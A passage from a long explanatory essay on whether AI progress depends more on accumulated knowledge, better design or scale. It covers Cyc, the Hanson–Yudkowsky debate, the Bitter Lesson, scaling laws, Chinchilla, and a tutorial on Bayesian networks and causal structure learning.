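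In 1993 Lenat was still sure that knowledge was the main obstacle. In a passage that Hanson added to his post, Guha and Lenat wrote that Cyc's central assumption was that content was "the bottleneck or chokepoint to achieving AI". They joked that researchers could get only so far by fiddling with "empty AIR" (architecture, implementation and representation). They changed Cyc's code only when it could not handle knowledge they wanted to add.

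According to Liu's *Cyc* (2025), the project eventually took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million over forty years, and produced some 30 million rules. That is ten times the labour and, before adjusting for inflation, four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted. Liu calls the essay an obituary and finds no evidence that Cyc ever became generally intelligent. He also notes that the company behind it was secretive, which makes its achievements hard for outsiders to judge.

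Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and Cyc was supposed to explain, step by step, why it had chosen each one. But people first had to add new medical information to Cyc, so the project resembled an ordinary expert system more than the self-educating machine Lenat had planned.

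Lenat expected Cyc to start learning efficiently from books within a decade or so, and it had not done so after four decades. This failure is strong evidence against his forecast, but weaker evidence that content matters less than he thought. Hanson suggested in 2011 that Cyc might still contain too little knowledge, or that Lenat had collected the wrong content or put it in the wrong format. Much of what people know consists of skills and perceptions that are hard to write down as logic, and Cyc had no body or senses to acquire them with.

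These excuses have a cost, though. If every failure to learn can mean that a system doesn't know enough yet, it's hard to see what result would count against the theory. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves insisted that AI researchers should build programs capable of proving them wrong. They had named a size at which the benefits should begin to appear, and by that standard the hypothesis did badly. (A frame holds several facts, so Cyc's 30 million rules are not thirty times their million frames.)

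In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees wholeheartedly with Lenat that a useful AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world, but he treats how to encode and use that knowledge as a separate question. This seems right, because Cyc mainly tested whether people can supply knowledge by writing it out as logic. A system could need as much knowledge as Lenat thought but get it in some other way.

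### A mind as a city

Besides drawing on Lenat, Hanson supported his case for content by comparing a mind to a city in *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010). New York owes its wealth to an enormous number of streets, pipes, firms, skills and acquaintances that have gradually adjusted to one another. Economists know some general reasons why cities prosper, but nobody expects a theorist to discover the secret of cities and use it to found a town that overtakes New York in a few weeks. If minds are similar, they improve through many small changes, and no single discovery about thinking will transform them.

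The following year Hanson debated Yudkowsky at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and summarised his argument in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on *Overcoming Bias*. Researchers have found that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Ideas with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many smaller ideas to support them, and few things have a wider scope than intelligence. Hanson added that older AI researchers tended to see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. He thought recent successes such as Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, came from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions.

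The comparison with a city fits awkwardly with Hanson's definition of content as small and modular. The parts of a city depend on one another, so an engineer can't simply move New York's subway to Houston. A mind like a city would indeed be hard to redesign, but its knowledge would also be hard to share, and Hanson had expected sharing to keep any one AI project from getting far ahead.

A more serious objection is that a city has no equivalent of training. Its parts have to adapt to one another through decades of building and bargaining. A neural network also has a huge number of interdependent parts, but a short procedure adjusts them all together. If a developer finds a better procedure, every part of the next network can improve without anyone redesigning the parts one by one. So a mind may well be as intricate as a city and still improve because of a single good learning method.

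The history of AI's use of raw text supports this objection. In 2008 Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, because no other source came close to it in size, scope and integration. A comment under his *Overcoming Bias* post quotes him as saying that an AI able to use Cyc should be feasible well before one able to use ordinary human writing. Another reader asked, with some scepticism, whether Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would skip curated databases and use Wikipedia and the open web instead.

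Language models did almost exactly that. Developers trained them on huge collections of ordinary writing, and the models learned to handle sentences like the one about the Statue of Liberty without anyone writing out the facts about statues. Cyc's careful structure made its knowledge easier for a logic program to use but limited that knowledge to what its staff could enter. The web was messy but contained far more, and predicting the next word turned out to be a good way to learn from it.

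Hanson was therefore wrong about which source would be easier to use, but right that a successful AI would inherit an enormous amount from humanity. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that needed much less help.

### The evidence from human culture

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky again cited the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence for powerful insights. Hanson replied that the main human advantage was culture. Language let people pass on precise ideas, and free hands and a wide range of habitats gave them more uses for what they learned. He thought each generation loses most of what the last one discovered until culture crosses a threshold, after which discoveries accumulate and a slight biological advantage can produce a huge gap.

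In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone else or understanding where a person was pointing.

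The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right on the physical tests, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74%, and both kinds of ape got roughly a third. If human brains were better at everything, the children should have been well ahead on both. The researchers concluded that humans have a special ability to learn from others, which then helps them acquire other skills.

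Critics objected that human experimenters ran the social tests, so the children were dealing with their own species and the apes were not. The children who matched the apes on the physical tests were also toddlers, whose reasoning had years left to develop. Even so, the experiment makes it less likely that humans owe their success to a large early advantage in general reasoning.

Herrmann's account also partly supports Yudkowsky. A talent for learning from other people is part of a mind's design, and Herrmann holds that it lets children acquire their other skills. A single design change of this kind might have been enough to start culture growing. Hanson can accept this and still argue that most of what a modern adult can do comes from accumulated culture.

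In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich similarly argues that humans survive by inheriting know-how that no individual could work out alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began to gather and grind it too, but they left out parts of the traditional preparation that makes it safe. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Burke and Wills wasted away despite eating plenty of the fern.

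The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a recipe whose steps had no obvious purpose, and they had little time to discover it by experiment. Cases like this show that ordinary human intelligence can't easily replace inherited knowledge. They don't show how well a much better learner would do. Someone must have discovered each step, but this probably took many people a long time, which is how Hanson expected most useful knowledge to grow.

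### Knowledge as data

In 2023 James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, made a modern version of the case for accumulated knowledge in a short blog post, *The "It" in AI Models Is the Dataset*. He had trained many generative models and noticed that different designs behaved much alike when trained on the same data. He concluded that a model's behaviour comes from its dataset, and that the design and training method only affect how efficiently it learns what the data contains.

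Betker reported his experience and gave no measurements. His claim also applies only to models that are large enough and train for long enough, and a poor design may never reach that point on an affordable budget. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency, so Betker's "only" leaves out most of what the other side cares about. But if Betker is right, two laboratories with similar budgets will build noticeably different models if their data differ, but not if they use the same data.

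Since then developers have begun to buy more specialised training data in the form of training environments, which are simulated settings with a task and an automatic way of checking the result. An environment might be a copy of an online shop in which a model has to return a faulty product, or a spreadsheet in which it has to build a financial forecast. The model makes many attempts, and the training procedure reinforces the ones that succeed. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on such environments over the following year.

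This trade looks a little like the market in content that Hanson imagined. Several laboratories can buy the same environment, and each can add or drop it without redesigning its model. The skill a model learns in that environment is not modular in the same way.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saw these purchases as a reason for scepticism in *Thoughts on AI Progress* (December 2025). He argued that there is little point in training AI systems on each piece of software in advance if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that general intelligence is not close if they won't. People can start work without special training on every program they may need. He mentions a biologist who had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a particular kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this, but her job contained many such tasks, and it made no sense to build a training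 programme for each.

One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Schools teach reading for much the same reason, and this doesn't mean that children can't learn on their own. Patel accepts this for widely used tools such as web browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge particular to one company or situation. Laboratories might also buy environments hoping that practice on many tasks helps a model handle new ones. We can't tell from the purchases whether that works; researchers would have to test models on kinds of work that none of the environments covered.

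Both sides can use Patel's argument. It suggests to Hanson that competence consists of many separate skills, which someone has to supply. Yudkowsky or Byrnes could answer that current systems need so many lessons because they learn badly, and that a better learner would pick up the biologist's job by working beside her for a few weeks.

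## The case that scale matters more than either

Hanson emphasised more knowledge and Yudkowsky emphasised better design. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI that general methods that can use more computation work best in the long run (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019).

The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now. With a fixed amount of computation, about the only way to improve a program is to build in more human knowledge of the problem. This works at first, and researchers find it satisfying. Then computers get faster, and a simpler method that can use the extra speed overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

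Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Researchers who had favored human knowledge complained that this brute-force search was not how people play. Much the same happened twenty years later in Go, where programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks now do much better with far less built in.

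Systems with far less built-in knowledge still have some. Sutton mentions that vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. This design relies on the human insight that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph. Sutton's examples also come from fields where a system can get plenty of practice. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner, but clinical trials can't be repeated on that scale.

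### What the lesson implies for the 2008 debate

Cyc is a clear example of the built-in knowledge Sutton warns against, though he doesn't mention it. He criticizes elaborate designs almost as strongly. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, symmetries or other agents. He argues that these are part of the outside world, so a system should learn about them itself. By this standard, a causal graph that an expert draws by hand is also built-in knowledge, although a general procedure for discovering causes from data might not be.

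Sutton does want developers to build in search and learning. Search means trying many possibilities before choosing one. He hopes for agents that "can discover like we can", which is very close to Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is the ability to learn. But they disagree about what has held machine learning back. Sutton nearly agrees with the expert in *Artificial Addition* who blamed a lack of computing power.

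Yudkowsky could reply that search and learning are themselves deep insights, and that not every version of them works. EURISKO searched and learned, but it stalled. Somebody has to find the versions that keep improving with more computation, and we can't judge how hard that is from Sutton's history, because it concentrates on the methods that worked.

### Scaling laws

Sutton offered no measurements, but researchers who trained language models soon had some. They usually measure a model's performance by its loss, which reflects how badly it predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

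A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from quantities such as the size of the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. Researchers find the five constants by training many models and choosing the values that best fit the results.

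Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the original estimates and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a small model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, this gives

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530.

Training on ten times as much text divides the last term by 10^0.3658, or about 2.3, and the loss falls to 2.33. Ten times as many parameters would have almost the same effect. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so either change multiplies it by ten.

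| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1× | 2.53 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 10× | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 10× | 2.33 |
| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 10× | 2.29 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100× | 2.13 |

A developer with ten times the compute does best to increase both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. If the model stays at a billion parameters, even unlimited text can't bring the loss below 2.17.

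A loss of 2.53 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%. A hundred times more compute raises that to 12%, and by this formula no amount would raise it above 16%. Forecasters like to work from compute because these returns are predictable, but each improvement takes far more compute than the last.

The formula predicts only the average loss, and a small change in the average can hide a large change in what a model can do. For example, most tokens in a mathematical proof may be easy to guess, but the proof fails if the model gets one of the hard ones wrong.

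### The shape of the network

If scale matters so much, the details of a network's layout might matter very little. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) tested this by training transformers with roughly the same number of parameters but different shapes, some with a few wide layers and others with many narrow ones. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of forty had little effect. A network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48.

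A 3% difference in loss is less trivial than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as models grow. In Kaplan's results, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, so making up a 3% difference would take nearly 50% more parameters, or around 80% more compute. But a designer would still gain much more from a tenfold increase in scale than from finding the ideal shape.

The kind of network mattered more. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a passage one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more context to use. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes later work by Tay and colleagues, who found that the constants in scaling laws vary significantly between architectures. Some designs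 therefore gain much more from extra compute than others.

This experiment is evidence against large gains from rearranging the layers of a transformer. It has little bearing on Yudkowsky's larger claim, which also covers how a system learns, because all of these models learned by predicting text.

### A correction about data

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this approach for about two years. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

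Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that the advice was wrong. They concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, with around 20 tokens for each parameter. They traced part of the error to the learning rate, which controls how much the training procedure changes the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value just as the data runs out. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, so results from partway through a run understated how well a model could do with less data, which distorted the comparison between adding data and adding parameters.

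To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher got 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

The corrected formula shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Its penalty for limited size was only 0.05, but its penalty for limited text was 0.13. Chinchilla was much better balanced, with both penalties at about 0.08.

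Hoffmann's team also made a mistake. The program that fitted their formula stopped too early, and the resulting constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the rest of the paper. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again without this error. The new fit agreed with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla had used.

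Chinchilla is awkward evidence for the view that scale alone matters. It beat Gopher with no more compute and almost the same design, mainly because it was trained on more text. Hanson could reasonably count this as support for his view, since the extra text contained more of what humanity already knew.

### The "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors and now the head of Anthropic, set out a view similar to Sutton's in a 2017 internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", before either the essay or the scaling laws appeared. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still believed it. He thinks the things that matter are the amount of compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of technical measures that keep the calculations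 stable. Clever new techniques, in his view, don't matter very much.

This list is broader than its name suggests. Good, varied data is content in Hanson's sense, and a suitable objective is an idea somebody has to think of. Predicting the next token may be the best example. Amodei's claim amounts to saying that there are few such ideas and that developers already have most of them.

Amodei also answered Patel's worry about training environments. The earliest GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. Its successor learned from a broad sample of the web and began to handle tasks it had never seen, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern. Developers began with mathematics contests and are adding many other tasks. He says the aim is to get models to generalise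 rather than to teach every skill separately.

Amodei says performance in reinforcement learning improves with training in the same regular way as before. But as Patel pointed out, nobody has published a scaling law for it like the ones for predicting text. Besiroglu's team could find Hoffmann's mistake because the results were public. Outsiders can't check Amodei's claim as closely, and his company has a large stake in it.

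Amodei concedes that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any human sees. He tentatively suggests that training supplies some of the useful structure that evolution built into human brains. He guesses that the puzzle doesn't matter in practice, because a trained model can learn quickly from its context, the text it is given as input. It matters a great deal under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

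### Finite text and the return to research

Scaling laws also imply that developers will need more and more text, but the supply of human writing is limited. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with ten trillion parameters should be trained on 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, raised this problem in a November 2025 conversation with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk investment, whereas research might produce nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

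Sutskever's deeper complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks current models resemble the first student, only more so, and that this helps explain why they can do brilliantly on tests yet keep reintroducing the same two bugs into a program.

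Many readers took him to mean that scaling was finished. Days later he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This makes his view harder to test, because better models don't count against it. A stronger test would be whether models come to need much less practice to learn an unfamiliar job.

His own company, Safe Superintelligence, is pursuing both research and scale. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, a deal in July 2026 was to give the company about ten times as much compute. Sutskever said its research concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", which sounds much like Byrnes. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) speculated that a first product was close.

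### Sutton's doubts about language models

Amodei regards his hypothesis as basically the same as Sutton's, but Sutton isn't sure that language models follow his lesson. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, as search overtook hand-written chess knowledge.

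Sutton's main objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, but a model that learns from text gets no such feedback from the world. Sutton also doesn't think predicting tokens counts as having a goal. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after developers gave them the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn about the physical world from experience.

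Patel also asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers become too attached to it.

The comparison with chess is weaker here than Sutton suggests. Chess programmers wrote their knowledge in by hand, so more computation did little to improve it. Language models acquire theirs through a general learning method, which is what Sutton recommended. Go is a better precedent for him, because AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and surpassed versions trained on them. But a Go program can practise repeatedly with little consequence, while a system learning to run a business or treat patients would have to make its early mistakes on real people.

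## How Bayesian networks represent and learn causal structure

If early mistakes on real patients would do too much harm, a system needs to predict what a treatment will do before anyone tries it. Bayesian networks, Yudkowsky's prime example of a deep insight, can make such predictions when their arrows represent causes.

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of probability tables. Arrows join the variables in the graph, and nobody can follow the arrows round in a loop. The variables with arrows into X are X's parents. X's table gives the probability of each value of X for every combination of its parents' values. To find the probability of a complete state of affairs, take the matching entry from each table and multiply them:

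P(x₁, ..., xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × ... × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". A product like this is always valid if each table includes every variable earlier in the list. A Bayesian network keeps only each variable's parents, assuming that once their values are known, the other earlier variables add no information about that variable.

### The burglar alarm

The alarm that the logicians struggled with is a good example. A burglary or an earthquake can set it off, and two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone the owner when they hear it. The graph therefore has arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, and from the alarm to each neighbour's call.

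Five yes-or-no variables have 32 possible combinations. A full table of their probabilities needs 31 numbers, since the probabilities add up to one and the last follows from the rest. The network needs one number for burglary, one for earthquake, four for the alarm and two for each neighbour, which makes 10. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. For thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each, the network needs no more than 240 numbers, while the full table needs more than a billion.

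These savings depend on leaving out the right arrows. The graph has no arrow from burglary to John's call because John reacts only to the alarm. If he can also see the burglar from his window, the network will give wrong answers.

Suppose that on any night the probability of a burglary is 0.001 and the probability of an earthquake is 0.002. Over a million nights, the network expects roughly the following:

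| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of alarm | Nights | Nights with alarm |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 0.94 | 998 | 938 |
| No | Yes | 0.29 | 1,998 | 579 |
| No | No | 0.001 | 997,002 | 997 |

The alarm rings on 2,516 nights, and a burglary occurs on 940 of them. So if the owner hears the alarm, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.001 to about 0.37. The alarm is evidence for the burglary even though the arrow runs from burglary to alarm.

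Suppose the radio then reports an earthquake. Only the two rows with an earthquake still matter, and just two of their 581 alarms involve a burglary, so the probability of a burglary falls to about 0.003. Statisticians call this effect explaining away. Once the alarm has rung, learning that one cause happened makes the other less likely, even though burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated.

Finally, suppose the owner's daughter sets off the alarm by hand. Its ringing is then not evidence of a burglary, so the probability of one is 0.001, as on any other night. This is an intervention, written do(alarm = on). To calculate its effects, we delete the arrows into the alarm, fix the alarm's value, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The arrows out of the alarm remain, so John and Mary may still phone.

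### When the arrows are causal

The arrows don't have to represent causes. The owner could instead draw arrows from the alarm to burglary and earthquake, and another from burglary to earthquake. This graph needs 11 numbers instead of 10, but it can give the same answers about anything the owner observes. It gives wrong answers only about interventions. For example, someone using it would conclude that pressing the alarm's test button makes a burglary 37% likely.

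Reading the arrows causally requires assuming that each runs from a direct cause to its effect, and that an intervention on a variable replaces only that variable's table. Setting off the alarm with its test button satisfies the second assumption fairly well, but setting it off by kicking in the front door does not, because that changes more than the alarm.

Probability tables alone cannot answer some questions, such as whether John would have phoned last night if the alarm had stayed silent. Answering this requires holding fixed everything else about last night, including John's mood. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) explains how a structural causal model does this. The model replaces each variable's table with an equation that computes the variable from its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. A program can then keep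 last night's noise, change the equation for the alarm and recompute whether John phones.

### What Pearl's work replaced

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s. Many AI researchers had given up on probability by then, because a full probability table doubles in size with every yes-or-no variable and nobody could supply so many numbers. Some used non-monotonic logics instead, while others attached a degree of certainty to each rule in an expert system and combined the certainties as the rules fired.

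Rules with certainties attached give the wrong answer in the alarm example. A program might have one rule that an earthquake probably means an alarm and another that an alarm probably means a burglary. Given a report of an earthquake, it would chain the rules and raise the likelihood of a burglary when it should lower it. A programmer can add an exception, but every new cause of an alarm will need another.

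Pearl's graphs removed the need for these exceptions and for most of the numbers. In 1982 he published belief propagation, a procedure in which each variable sends its neighbours a summary of the evidence on its side of the graph. When the graph branches like a tree, a few rounds of messages give the exact probability of every variable. If many paths cross, exact calculation may take too long, and programs have to approximate.

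Pearl later worked out when someone can predict the result of an intervention without performing it. Suppose doctors give an intensive treatment to 90% of high-risk patients but only 10% of low-risk patients, and that the two groups are the same size. Survival rates are as follows:

| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-risk | 60% | 50% |
| Low-risk | 95% | 90% |
| Everyone, as observed | 63.5% | 86% |
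| Everyone, under do(treatment) | 77.5% | 70% |

The treatment helps both groups, yet treated patients die more often, since most of them were high-risk to begin with. If risk is the only thing that affects both treatment and survival, the remedy is to compare patients within each risk group and then average the groups by their share of the whole population:

P(survival | do(treatment)) = sum over risk groups of P(survival | treatment, risk) × P(risk)

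Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, extends this to more complicated graphs. According to Stith and colleagues, its rules are complete, meaning that they can produce the formula for an effect whenever the graph and the observed probabilities are enough to determine it.

Yudkowsky understandably counted Bayesian networks as a deep insight. They use one representation of dependence for diagnosis, prediction, explaining away and the effects of actions, which previously seemed to need separate methods. They also made precise the habit of looking for causes, the one kind of knowledge he counted as architecture.

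But the same example could also support Hanson's view. The alarm network is useless until someone supplies its arrows and ten numbers, and each table is a small feature that an engineer can replace without changing the rest. By Hanson's definition, the tables are content. Pearl's insight reduced how much content a system needs and showed how to use it, but it leaves open where a machine would get that content.

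### What observation can reveal

Causal-structure learning is the attempt to infer the arrows from data. The main clues are independences, cases where knowing one variable says nothing about another. The alarm network contains the three basic patterns:

- a chain, burglary → alarm → John's call
- a fork, John's call ← alarm → Mary's call
- a collider, burglary → alarm ← earthquake

In the chain and the fork, the two outer variables are related, but they become independent once we know whether the alarm rang. In the collider, they start out independent and become related once we know about the alarm. So observations can distinguish a collider from the other two patterns, but not a chain from a fork or from the same chain running backwards.

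Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, not counting any collider whose two causes are themselves joined. Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 classes:

| Pairs joined | Graphs | Classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 12 | 6 |
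| Three | 6 | 1 |

With two pairs joined, any of the three variables can be in the middle, and each choice gives one collider and a group of three indistinguishable graphs. With all three pairs joined, the graphs imply no independences, so all six are indistinguishable. More observations of the same kind don't help tell the graphs in a group apart, because they can all fit the data equally well.

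Stronger assumptions can sometimes distinguish between graphs in the same class. Suppose A causes B, and B is a multiple of A plus independent noise that does not follow a bell curve. If a statistician fits a line predicting B from A, the errors are independent of A, but if they predict A from B, the errors still depend on B. This difference reveals the causal direction. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, list several assumptions of this kind and describe them as hard to verify.

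### Learning a graph by testing for independence

PC, which takes its name from its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works from independences alone. On the alarm data it would go through these steps:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line that has no direction. Five variables give ten lines.
2. Test whether each pair is independent. Burglary and earthquake are, so delete the line between them.
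3. Test the remaining pairs again while holding one other variable fixed. With the alarm fixed, neither burglary nor earthquake is related to either call, and the two calls aren't related to each other. Delete those five lines. If necessary, go on to hold two or more variables fixed.
4. Look for colliders among the four remaining lines. Burglary and earthquake both connect to the alarm but not to each other, and PC separated them without holding the alarm fixed. So the alarm must be a collider, with arrows coming in from both.
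5. Work out any other directions that follow. If John's call had an arrow into the alarm, it would form a collider with burglary, which step 3 ruled out. The arrow must run from the alarm to the call, and the same goes for Mary.

PC recovers the whole graph in this case. It couldn't do so from burglary, alarm and John's call alone, because those form a chain, and two other graphs imply the same conditional independencies. Adding the earthquake lets PC determine the direction of the other arrows.

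The procedure needs a lot of data. The table above has only two nights in a million with both a burglary and an earthquake, and a million nights is more than 2,700 years. Researchers could collect records from many houses instead, but weak or rare effects are hard to detect in any finite sample. A mistaken test can delete a real line, and the procedure may then get the directions of other arrows wrong.

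PC also assumes that variables are never independent by coincidence. Exercise burns fat but may make people eat more, and if these effects cancelled exactly, PC would find exercise and weight unrelated. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones.

### Learning a graph by scoring it

The other traditional approach gives each graph a score and searches for the best one. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

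BIC = ln(L) − (k/2) × ln(n)

L is the probability of the data under the network with its best-fitting tables, k is the number of probabilities in those tables, and n is the number of records. The second term penalizes complexity. Without it, adding arrows would never make the score worse, and the best-scoring network would have an arrow between every pair of variables.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 52% of the time when one person tosses it and 48% when another does, and they toss it equally often. An arrow from "who tossed" to "heads" adds one number to the tables. With 10,000 tosses, the arrow raises ln(L) by about 8 and the penalty by 4.6, so it improves the BIC score. With 1,000 tosses, it raises ln(L) by only about 0.8 and the penalty by 3.5, so the network scores better without it.

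Greedy search starts with an empty graph. At each step, it considers every way to add, remove or reverse one arrow without creating a loop, and makes the change that improves the score most. It stops when no such change improves the score. Each variable contributes separately to BIC, so the program needs to rescore only the variables whose parents have changed. The search can get stuck on a graph that could be improved only by making two or more changes at once.

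BIC gives equivalent graphs the same score, so like PC, it cannot choose between them. Greedy equivalence search (GES) avoids comparing these tied graphs by moving between equivalence classes instead of individual graphs.

Programs search greedily because there are too many graphs to check them all. Four variables allow 543 graphs, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 130 years to score at a billion graphs a second. Cleverer methods avoid scoring every graph, but finding the best one is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues report in *DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018) that methods guaranteed to find the best graph could handle only a few dozen variables, while approximate methods could handle thousands.

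### A neat idea and a misleading test

Zheng and colleagues proposed NOTEARS, a method that avoids stepping from graph to graph. It stores the strength of every possible arrow in a square grid of numbers called W, where zero means no arrow. It then adjusts all the strengths gradually, much as training adjusts a neural network, to reduce the error in predicting each variable from the others.

The hard part is to prevent loops, because a graph either has one or doesn't, and gradual adjustment needs something that changes smoothly. Zheng and colleagues found a formula that equals zero exactly when W has no loops:

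h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

Here d is the number of variables. W∘W squares every strength so that positive and negative effects can't cancel. The rest of the formula multiplies the squared strengths along every round trip through the graph and adds the results, giving less weight to longer trips. If two variables affect each other with strength 1, h is about 1.09. If one strength falls to 0.1, h falls to about 0.01, and it reaches zero when that arrow disappears. The program can therefore remove a loop by gradually weakening one of its arrows.

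The whole method fits in about 50 lines of Python and beat existing methods in the original tests, so it looked like another compact insight. Three years later, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that much of its success came from an unintended feature of those tests.

Researchers usually test structure learning on simulated data, because they know the true graph. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus some noise. Variables further along the arrows accumulate noise from all their ancestors, so they tend to vary more. Sorting the variables by variance, from lowest to highest, can therefore often recover the causal order.

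In a simulation where B equals A plus noise, and both A and the noise have variance 1 (a measure of spread), B has variance 2. NOTEARS selects the graph with the smaller total squared error, which is 2 for A → B and 2.5 for B → A, so it gets the direction right. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its values by ten, and the totals become 101 for A → B and 52 for B → A. NOTEARS then selects B → A, although only the units have changed.

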